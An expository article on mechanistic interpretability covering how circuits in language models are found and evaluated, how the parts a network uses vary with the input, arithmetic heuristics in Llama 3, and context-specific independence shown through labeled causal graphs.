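# Input-dependent circuits and context-specific causal structure in neural networks

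## What a circuit is, and why one is reported per task

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how the parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. To explain a particular behaviour, they usually look for a circuit, a small part of the network that they claim can carry out the behaviour almost as well when the rest of the network is disabled. They have published circuits for many tasks, mostly in language models, including completing a sentence with the right name, making a verb agree with its subject and continuing a span of years.

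For nearly all of these circuits, researchers run the network on a few hundred prompts from one task, combine the measurements and report a single circuit for that task. The network's weights are the same for every prompt, but the network may use different parts to perform the task on different prompts. Whether it does is an open question, and the evidence is mixed.

### The network as a graph

The language models in question are transformers, which take a text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every possible next token a score, called its logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. At each token position, the network keeps a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something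 and adds the result back in, so the stream is always the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel, because all layers communicate through it and it does no processing itself.

Two kinds of component use this channel, attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at one position assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies some information from them. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the channel. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons, which are small conventional neural networks) work on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the one circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP block.

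Because the stream is a sum, a component's input splits into one contribution from each earlier component. This lets researchers draw the network as a directed graph, called the computation graph. Its nodes are the heads, the MLP blocks, the input and the output, and an edge runs from each component to every later component that can read its output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 158 nodes. The edge count is so high because each head has three inputs with their own edges (the query and the key, which determine where it attends, and the value, which determines what it copies). A circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

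### One prompt, clean and corrupted

After the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild* and traced a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. They generated prompts from 15 templates with slots for names, places and objects, and measured performance by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

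To find out which parts produce that difference, researchers usually compare the original prompt (the clean prompt) with a corrupted prompt, which is as similar as possible but lacks the feature that determines the answer. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". Neither Mary nor John is the giver here, and the model rates the two names about equally.

In patching, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and stores every activation (the numbers each component outputs). The researcher then runs the clean prompt again, replacing one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the logit difference collapses, the component was carrying information needed for the answer. The researcher can also do the reverse and put a clean value into a corrupted run. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026),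 in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the first swap as a test of necessity and the second as a test of sufficiency. To patch an edge instead of a whole component, the researcher changes only what one receiving component gets from the sender.

Cruder ways to ablate, or disable, a component are to set its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. The argument for patching is that it gives the component only values that it takes on some actual input, whereas a zero may be unlike anything the later layers ever receive.

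However, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, that the choice of corrupted prompt largely defines the task. Replacing the second "John" with "Bob" identifies the parts of the network that distinguish the giver from the receiver. Parts that only establish that some name should come next do the same thing on both prompts, so patching them changes nothing and the experiment misses them.

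Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads by patching backwards from the output, and sorted the heads into seven classes. Three of these classes form the core of the circuit. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they steer the attention of the name mover heads away from "John". The name mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. Wang and colleagues chose the heads in the circuit by their effect on the logit difference, averaged over many random prompts.

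### The standard procedure

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that earlier researchers had followed by hand and automates its most laborious part.

1. Choose a task, such as IOI, and a metric, such as the logit difference.
2. Build a dataset: some hundreds of clean prompts, each with its corrupted partner.
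3. Give every edge an attribution score on every prompt, a number that estimates how much the edge contributes to the output there.
4. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
5. Rank the edges by their average and keep the top ones.
6. Check on fresh prompts that the resulting circuit is faithful, meaning that it recovers most of the model's behaviour with everything else ablated.

Researchers usually do the last two steps together, adding edges until the circuit reaches a target. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) used 500 examples per task and took the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 per cent of the model's performance.

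Conmy and colleagues give two reasons for studying one task at a time. Reverse-engineering everything a language model can do is currently intractable, and a circuit for a sharply defined behaviour should be easier to interpret than the mixture behind a vague one. Researchers therefore pick narrow tasks partly in the hope of isolating one algorithm.

The common methods differ mainly in how they measure an edge's importance. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery; Conmy and colleagues) works back from the output and permanently deletes an edge if patching it shifts the model's predictions by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching each edge without patching it. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG; Hanna and colleagues,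 2024) averages that gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts.

The gradient methods exist because real patching is slow: each edge needs its own run of the model. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the EAP score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the slope of the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) with respect to the input of $v$. In words: how far the sender's output would move, times how steeply the result responds. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges at once.

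EAP can miss an important edge because it measures the slope of the loss only at the clean prompt. If the loss is flat there and climbs only further along the path to the corrupted prompt, EAP scores the edge near zero. EAP-IG measures the slope at several points along the path. Hanna and colleagues used five points and found that EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. A version of EAP-IG also did best on average on MIB.

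EAP scores are still estimates. When Syed and colleagues plotted them against true patching effects on a small model, the correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), even though EAP recovered previously published circuits about as well as ACDC did, or better. The scores seem to be good for ranking edges but much less good for measuring the size of an effect. The errors are tolerable if one only needs the top-ranked edges, but they are a bigger worry when the scores come from a single prompt, because they aren't averaged out across prompts.

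### Faithfulness and overlap

Write $G$ for the full model, $C$ for the circuit and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything ablated, which in the patching setup amounts to running it on the corrupted prompt. With $m$ as the metric, faithfulness is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then $f = (2.9 - 0.5)/(3.5 - 0.5) = 0.8$, so the circuit recovers 80 per cent of the logit difference lost to full ablation. The value can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.8 would score 1.1, because it omits parts of the model that lower the logit difference. Wang and colleagues found two such parts, attention heads called negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. A circuit with a logit difference of 0.2 would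 score −0.1, which is worse than the fully ablated model's score of 0.

A faithfulness score is normally a mean over the test prompts, so the 0.8 above could come from a circuit that recovers 80% of the behaviour on every prompt, or from one that recovers all of it on 80% of prompts and none on the rest. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes to the ablation method can shift the scores a good deal, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

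A faithful circuit also doesn't have to contain everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the answer. Each circuit is perfectly faithful alone, even though it leaves out the other. They found something similar in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over.

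For comparing two circuits edge by edge, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number in either:

$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are their sets of edges. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. For scale, two random selections of 5 per cent of a network's edges would overlap by about 0.03, so a middling value is a long way above chance. The measure punishes differences in size: a 50-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 200-edge one gets only 0.25.

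The number of edges two circuits share does not always show how faithful each is on the other's task. In their 2025 comparison of ten tasks in five models, Hanna and colleagues found little overlap between the circuits of different tasks (a median of 0.11), and only slightly more among tasks that test the form of language, such as verb agreement (0.15). Yet the circuits for these formal tasks performed one another's tasks better than they performed tasks that require reasoning or knowledge.

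### Where the single mechanism comes in

After the third step of the procedure, the researcher has a separate set of scores for every prompt. The fourth step averages these into one number per edge, which discards the differences between prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that averaging implicitly treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation, and that no later step tests this assumption or allows for more than one circuit. ACDC never computes a separate score for each prompt, but it makes the same assumption because it decides whether to delete an edge based on a change averaged over the dataset.

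Averaging scores across inputs is a reasonable way to reduce noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which gradient-based scores varied widely from input to input. Averaging helps if that variation is estimation error, but if the model uses different parts on different prompts, averaging hides those differences. The spread of the scores alone does not show which is happening. Current practice tends to treat the variation as error. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on MIB, methods that filter out components with unstable contributions did particularly well. Such filtering is sensible when the goal is one good circuit per task, but a component that matters a great deal on a few prompts and not at all on the rest could also look unstable.

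So "does this task have one circuit?" is really several questions, and they need different evidence.

To see whether the method finds different subgraphs for different prompts, one can measure the Jaccard overlap between prompt-level circuits, each obtained from a single prompt and its corrupted partner. But a low overlap may only mean that the scores were noisy, or that the network has several interchangeable routes and the method happened to keep a different one each time.

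Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that a difference in structure between circuits is not enough to establish a difference in mechanism, although researchers commonly treat it that way. One has to test what the circuits do, for instance by running the circuit found on one set of prompts on another set. Shared structure doesn't establish a shared mechanism either. An edge in the graph shows that a route matters but not what information travels along it, so the model could use exactly the same edges differently on two prompts.

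The standard procedure returns one circuit averaged over a task's prompts, and this circuit need not match the subgraph for any single prompt. High faithfulness does not rule out a mismatch, because a circuit that combines two mechanisms can score well on the prompts of both. Rai and colleagues found this when they deliberately mixed two tasks in one dataset.

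## How one fixed network uses different parts for different inputs

A network's fixed weights scale activations that change from prompt to prompt. When a component's activation is zero, it contributes nothing to later components, however large the connecting weights are. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a circuit so that its nodes and edges may both depend on the input.

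### Where the gates are

A gate is anything in the network that controls how much of another signal gets through. The simplest one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a hidden unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) splits the unit into two factors:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(q) = q \cdot G(q), \qquad G(q) = 1 \text{ if } q > 0, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

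The weights stay fixed across inputs while the pattern of ones and zeros changes, so each input has its own active sub-network. Take a path that starts at one input, runs through one hidden unit per layer and ends at the output. It carries a signal only if every unit along it is on. *Disentangling deep neural networks with rectified linear units using duality* (2021) uses this to describe the whole network as a collection of paths. Without constant terms, the output is

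$$y(x) = \sum_p x_p \, A(x,p) \, v(p)$$

where $x_p$ is the input value at the start of path $p$, $v(p)$ is the product of the weights along the path, and $A(x,p)$ is the product of its gates. Training fixes $v(p)$, and the input determines the other two factors. One can then compare two inputs by counting the paths that are open for both.

Many language models use smoother units. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, uses the SiLU function, which multiplies $q$ by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as $q$ grows. Such a unit is almost never exactly off, so paths are open to varying degrees.

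Attention heads have a different kind of gate, the attention weights, which the network recomputes for every prompt. The head scores each source token, then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total so that the weights add up to 1. If two source tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the second token's score rises to 4, the weights become 0.12 and 0.88. The head then copies much less from the first token, even though that token's score hasn't changed.

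A model can use the same attention heads to different degrees on different prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* compares prompts that describe a task in words with prompts that give examples. The model used some heads for both styles, and how strongly a prompt activated them helped explain how well the model did. At least some failures occurred because representations of competing tasks diluted the signal of the right one.

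In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several MLP blocks side by side, called experts. A small router scores them for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The model doesn't compute the others, so they contribute exactly nothing. Because the router chooses token by token, a single prompt can use different experts at different positions. GPT-2 small and the Llama 3 models discussed below have no experts, so they use only the softer kinds of gating.

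Backup components, such as the backup name movers in the IOI circuit, respond to the state of another component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) gives a toy model of this:

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad f(x,u) = 0 \text{ if } x = u, \text{ and } u \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $u$ is the input, $x$ is the main component, which normally equals $u$, and $f$ is the backup. On an ordinary run the backup contributes nothing and $y = u$. If a researcher sets $x$ to zero, the backup supplies $u$ and the output doesn't change. Ablating only the backup also changes nothing, because it was already zero. Only ablating both reveals that the output depends on them. This redundancy is one reason a task can have several equally good circuits.

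To trace a single prompt, Arora and colleagues freeze the gates (the attention weights, the SiLU factors and the normalisation) at their values on that prompt. This makes it easy to compute attributions for the rest of the network with one gradient. The result is the effective network for that prompt, but because the attention weights are frozen, the method attributes nothing to the components that determined where a head attends.

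### A selector with two hidden units

A network with three inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the effect. The inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $g$ are each 0 or 1, and

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - g), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - (1 - g)), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

| $g$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
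| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the top four rows, $y$ equals $x_1$, and in the bottom four it equals $x_2$. When $g = 0$, the second unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$, which is zero for either value of $x_2$, so $x_2$ has no influence on the output. When $g = 1$, $x_1$ has no influence for the same reason. The weights stay the same, but the selected input reaches the output through a different hidden unit in each case.

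So the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ always exists in the weights, but it carries an effect only in the context $g = 0$. A drawing of the network that shows just the weights would include it in both contexts. (Labeled graphs, the subject of the next section, write such conditions on the edges themselves.)

Whether an edge can carry an effect also depends on the values that reach it. At $g = 1$, the edge from $x_1$ carries no effect only because $x_1$ never exceeds 1. An input of 1.5 would give $h_1 = 0.5$, and the edge would carry an effect. *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems* (Rabel, Günther and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with a quantity that depends on temperature only above freezing, in a place where winter temperatures never get that high. A graph of the winter data would leave out the edge from temperature to that quantity, but a graph of the underlying mechanism would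 keep it, because the mechanism is the same all year.

Researchers can read a neural network's weights, so they know which edges exist, but not necessarily which ones matter on the prompts they are studying. An edge that shows no effect on a hundred prompts from one template may still matter on a prompt that moves its inputs into a different range.

### The effect depends on the corrupted input

Patching compares two runs, so what it finds in the selector network depends on both of them.

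| Clean $(g, x_1, x_2)$ | Corrupted | $y$, clean to corrupted | What differs between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 to 0 | $x_1$, $h_1$ |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | 1 to 0 | $g$, $h_1$ |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0 to 1 | $g$, $h_2$ |
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | 1 to 1 | $g$, $h_1$, $h_2$ |

In the top row, only $x_1$ changes. The researcher finds the route from $x_1$ through $h_1$ to the output but learns nothing about the gate, which has the same value in both runs. The result is correct for $g = 0$ but wrong as a description of the whole network, because the output follows $x_2$ when $g = 1$.

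In the next two rows, only $g$ changes, and the gate's effect is now visible. The two clean inputs differ, so the results implicate $h_1$ in one experiment and $h_2$ in the other.

In the bottom row, $g$ also changes, but the output stays at 1 because $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal, so it doesn't matter which one the network selects. Patching $g$ therefore changes the output only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ. The network's internal values still change in this row. Patching only the edge from $g$ to $h_1$ would lower the output to 0, and patching only the edge from $g$ to $h_2$ would raise it to 2. These effects cancel when the whole gate changes. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were both 0, patching either edge alone would not change the output.

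EAP can also miss an effect in the selector because of its weakness with flat slopes. On the clean input (0, 0, 1), both hidden units sit exactly at their thresholds, where software normally treats the slope of a ReLU as zero. EAP therefore gives the gate a score of zero, although flipping the gate changes the output from 0 to 1. EAP-IG detects this effect.

Comparing each activation with zero avoids the need to choose a corrupted prompt. Arora and colleagues do this for text that has no natural partner. They multiply a neuron's activation by its gradient, instead of multiplying the difference between two runs by the gradient. A neuron that is equally active on the clean and corrupted prompts can then get a nonzero score. But changing the baseline only changes which cases the method misses. The selector's gate would still score zero whenever $g = 0$, since there is nothing to remove.

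The same dependence appears in a real model, Llama 3 8B (8 billion parameters). Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, ran it on pairs of sums that differed in only one number. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time, at the last position, to find the layer at which information about the numbers arrives there. The effect appeared at layer 16 when the sums differed in their first number and at layer 15 when they differed in their second. A researcher who varied only the first number would have concluded that layer 15 plays no part in moving this information.

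### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Arithmetic in language models is probably the best-documented case of network parts that are used only for particular inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "226 - 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300. Every number, including the answer, was a single token, so the model produced the whole answer in one step. For each operator, they used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to test it, using only prompts the model answered correctly.

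For the corrupted prompt they drew another sum at random, for example "21 + 17 =", so that the experiment could expose parts that read either number or the operator. They measured the effect of patching a component by

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right) - 1$$

where $r$ and $r'$ are the correct answers to the clean and the corrupted prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ are the model's probabilities before and after patching. The score rises when patching makes the corrupted answer more likely or the clean answer less likely. They averaged it over the prompts for each component.

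The circuit they found had an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four operators. It contains the MLP blocks plus six attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, and 20 for multiplication. Three heads serve all four operators. One copies the operator to the last position, one in layer 16 copies the first number there, and one in layer 15 copies the second. Baeumel and colleagues later saw each number arrive in these same layers.

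At this level the circuit for an operator looks much the same for every prompt, but it varies inside the MLP blocks. From layer 16 onwards, a simple classifier could extract the correct answer from the last position, so Nikankin and colleagues examined the individual neurons (hidden units) in those layers' MLP blocks. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high faithfulness. The sets of important neurons for any two operators had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.54, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 70 per cent of their neurons.

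Nikankin and colleagues plotted neurons' activations against the two numbers in an arithmetic problem, and many of the plots showed a recognisable pattern. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. Other neurons respond to results with a particular remainder, such as 2 when divided by 5, to a pattern of digits, or to problems in which both numbers are equal. Some of these neurons directly raise the logits of the matching answers, and others pass on a property of one number for later layers to use. The problem 226 − 68 fits several patterns, and each of the matching neurons adds a little to the logit of 158. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules are separate and no fixed order connects them.

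A neuron counted as matching a pattern if at least 60 per cent of the prompts that activated it most fit that pattern. By this test, 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons for each operator matched at least one pattern.

Labels like these are weak evidence on their own, since people can find patterns in many plots, so the researchers also ran two knockout tests. In one, they disabled all the neurons labelled with a single pattern and compared prompts that fit the pattern with prompts that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and generally fell less on the others. Accuracy on the fitting prompts did not fall further partly because other patterns also support the answer to each prompt, and partly because some neurons fail to respond to prompts that fit their pattern.

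In the other test, the researchers took a prompt, used its numbers to work out which patterns it fits, and disabled the neurons that matched those patterns best. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from patterns the prompt doesn't fit. This test gives the stronger evidence that the network uses different neurons for different inputs, because the researchers could predict which neurons a prompt needs from its numbers alone.

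Their account of the model's mistakes was less clear. On average, the prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, though one might expect fewer. Those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. The researchers also concede that they defined the patterns themselves, and that models which split numbers into single digits might work differently.

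### Later work on arithmetic

Later researchers have mostly disputed the claim that language models use no algorithm for arithmetic. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the literature into a camp that finds algorithms and a camp that finds heuristics.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, belong to the first camp. They studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had used, and the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Together these form a kind of helix. They propose that the model adds two numbers by rotating one position by the other, as on a clock face. On the circle with period 10, moving 5 steps from 7 leads to 2, the last digit of 12.

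On this account, the same computation handles every sum, and the neurons that fire for particular patterns are parts of that computation. A neuron that reads the circle with period 10 would respond to all sums with a certain last digit, and so would a neuron that implements a remainder heuristic. The firing patterns alone therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

The evidence for the clock is also incomplete. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of the important neurons in GPT-J with values predicted from the helix, the model kept about 75 per cent of its performance. They could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one method among several. The answer's helix also had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. The method may differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that small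 models trained from scratch on single-token addition can learn different strategies, depending on the optimizer.

Baeumel and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the accounts. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B and other models that separately handle the units, tens and hundreds digits. In one example, they ran 347 + 231 but replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512. The answer changed from 578 to 573, taking its last digit from the other sum's answer, 773. Across 200 additions in Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the intended answer 51 per cent of the time for units, 33 per cent for tens and 68.5 per cent for hundreds. The groups averaged about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer, so this division is much coarser than one based on a few hundred specialised neurons.

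These groups contained the familiar patterns. A neuron that responds to even results belonged to the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The researchers suggest the heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit circuits, though they describe this comparison as small and exploratory. The main experiments avoided sums with carries. In a separate test, swapping in units that should have caused a carry mostly changed the last digit and not the tens digit, so some other part of the model probably handles carrying.

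Whichever account is right, which neurons contribute depends on the numbers in the prompt. The wording seems to matter less. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as plain sums, word problems and Python code. They ranked the neurons separately for each format, and the three rankings agreed best on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

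Naganna and colleagues then took calculations that the model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama 3 8B, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

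The experiment shows only that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in either format. The copied activations come from late layers of a run that was about to give the correct answer, so they probably already carry that answer, and the original fault could lie earlier. The neurons' roles were also only partly stable. On average, 31 per cent of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B matched exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats, although the overlap between any two formats was higher, at 0.75. The study also leaves out the attention heads that bring the numbers to the last position. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier work in which a set of attention routes that was sufficient for plain sums failed on word problems and code, so the formats may share late neurons but differ in how the numbers reach the last position.

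## Context-specific independence and labeled causal graphs

The selector network and the arithmetic neurons both contain connections that matter only under some conditions. Statisticians have studied this situation since the 1990s in Bayesian networks, which model how random variables depend on one another. Their theory defines what it means for a dependence to disappear in a context and gives a way to show this on a graph.

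### Independence that holds only in some contexts

A Bayesian network is a directed acyclic graph together with a probability table for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, which are the variables with an edge into it. Missing edges stand for conditional independences. Two variables $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given a third variable $S$ if

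$$p(a \mid b, s) = p(a \mid s)$$

for every value $a$ and every pair of values $b$ and $s$ that can occur together. In words: someone who already knows $S$ learns nothing more about $A$ from $B$.

Sometimes this is true for some values and false for others. Tikka, Hyttinen and Karvanen (2020), in *Identifying Causal Effects via Context-specific Independence Relations*, give the example of an antibiotic whose dose normally affects the number of bacteria. If a mutation has made the bacteria resistant, the dose and the number of bacteria are independent. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (1996), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, gave this idea a formal definition. $A$ and $B$ are independent given $S$ in the context $C = c$ if

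$$p(a \mid b, c, s) = p(a \mid c, s)$$

for all $a$, $b$ and $s$ such that $b$, $c$ and $s$ can occur together. The difference from the first definition is that $c$ is one fixed value. If $C$ is the mutation, the equation holds when the mutation is present and fails when it is absent. In a probability table, context-specific independence (CSI) shows up as repeated rows: as long as $C = c$, the probabilities are the same whatever the value of $B$.

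Pensar, Nyman and colleagues (2013) explain the idea in *Labeled Directed Acyclic Graphs* with an older example about a guard at a secured building. Everyone who approaches is a worker, an approved visitor or a spy. Spies are mostly men and always wear badges to fool the guard. Visitors don't have badges. Female workers tend to wear theirs more often than male workers. The guard has to work out a person's type from their gender and whether they wear a badge. The graph has edges from type to gender, from type to badge and from gender to badge.

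The number of free parameters is the number of probabilities needed to fill in the tables. Type has three values but needs only two probabilities, because they determine the third. Gender needs one probability for each type, which makes three. Badge wearing needs one for each combination of type and gender, which makes six, for a total of 11.

However, gender makes a difference to badge wearing only among workers. Male and female spies have identical rows in the table, as do male and female visitors. The badge table therefore needs two probabilities for workers, one for spies and one for visitors, which lowers the total to 9. The reduction is small here, but it can be large for a variable with many parents, because every two-valued parent doubles the size of the table.

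Among spies, badge wearing is trivially independent of gender because all spies wear one. Any quantity that is constant in a context is independent of everything in that context. The same applies to a neural network unit that stays off throughout a context, because its output is always zero.

### Labels on edges

An ordinary graph has to include the edge from gender to badge because badge depends on gender among workers, so it doesn't show that the two are independent among spies and visitors. Pensar and colleagues mark this exception by labeling the edge {spy, visitor}. A graph with such labels is called a labeled directed acyclic graph, or LDAG.

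For the formal definition, take an edge from $i$ to $j$, and let $L$ stand for all the other parents of $j$. The label is the set of all combinations of values of $L$ for which $X_j$ does not depend on $X_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{(i,j)} = \{\, x_L : X_j \perp X_i \mid X_L = x_L \,\}$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of". If the set is empty, the edge has no label, and $i$ matters to $j$ whatever the values of the other parents. An edge into a variable with only one parent can't have a label, since there are no other parents to supply a context.

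In the selector network, the output $y$ equals $x_1$ when $g = 0$ and $x_2$ when $g = 1$. If we ignore the hidden units and treat the three inputs as the parents of $y$, the labels are as follows.

| Edge | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to y$ | $g = 1$ | $x_1$ has no influence when the gate selects $x_2$ |
| $x_2 \to y$ | $g = 0$ | $x_2$ has no influence when the gate selects $x_1$ |
| $g \to y$ | $x_1 = x_2$ | the gate has no influence when both inputs are the same |

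Formally, a label is a list of values, so the last one is {(0,0), (1,1)}. Each label covers two of the four combinations of the other two inputs. Pensar and colleagues suggest that this proportion indicates how strong the dependence along an edge is, although it doesn't account for how often each combination occurs.

They also require labels to be maximal, so a label must include every combination that follows from the other labels. Suppose a variable has parents $B$, $C$ and $D$. When $C = 1$, $D$ never matters, and when $C = 1$ and $D = 0$, $B$ doesn't matter either. Since changing $D$ makes no difference when $C = 1$, $B$ also doesn't matter when $C = 1$ and $D = 1$. A maximal graph includes this last combination in the label on the edge from $B$, so a reader can find every such independence on the edges without deriving it. If an edge's label contains every combination, the edge never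 matters and is deleted.

Boutilier and colleagues used decision trees instead of labels. A tree for the selector would test $g$ first, then $x_1$ if $g = 0$ and $x_2$ if $g = 1$. This tree shows that $x_2$ is irrelevant when $g = 0$ and that $x_1$ is irrelevant when $g = 1$, because in each case the corresponding branch doesn't test that variable. It doesn't show that $g$ is irrelevant when $x_1 = x_2$, because every branch starts with $g$. A tree that tests $x_1$ and $x_2$ first would show this but hide the other two facts. A single tree has to test the variables in some order, so it can't show all three facts at once, as the labels do.

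Decision graphs avoid the problem by merging branches that lead to the same result, but they can also merge branches when there is no context-specific independence. For example, if an output is 1 when exactly one of its two parents is 1, a decision graph can merge the combinations (0,1) and (1,0) because they give the same result. But each parent affects the output whatever the value of the other, so an LDAG has no labels here.

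*A New Perspective on Learning Context-Specific Independence* (Shen, Choi and Darwiche, 2020) goes further by letting any function define a context. For example, a context could be all the combinations of parent values for which a small neural network's output exceeds a threshold. This is more flexible, but makes it harder to see which parent no longer matters.

Another approach, called a multinet, is to draw a separate graph for each context. The guard example would have one graph for workers, with an edge from gender to badge, and one for spies and visitors, without that edge. *Contextual Weak Independence in Bayesian Networks* (2013) contrasts this approach with a single network that uses CSI. Separate graphs are easy to read, but each distinct context may need its own, and it takes some work to see what they have in common. An LDAG represents all the contexts in one graph, but Rabel and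 colleagues note that LDAGs are harder to read than a graph for one context because they contain so much more information.

Some circuit researchers already build something like a multinet. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) extracts two circuits from a language model, one for when the model answers from a passage in the prompt and one for when it ignores the passage and answers from memory.

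### Reading the graph in one context

A context fixes some of the variables in an LDAG at particular values. Deleting every edge whose label the context satisfies gives the context-specific graph. A context satisfies a label if it fixes at least one of the label's variables and the label contains every joint assignment to its variables that agrees with the context.

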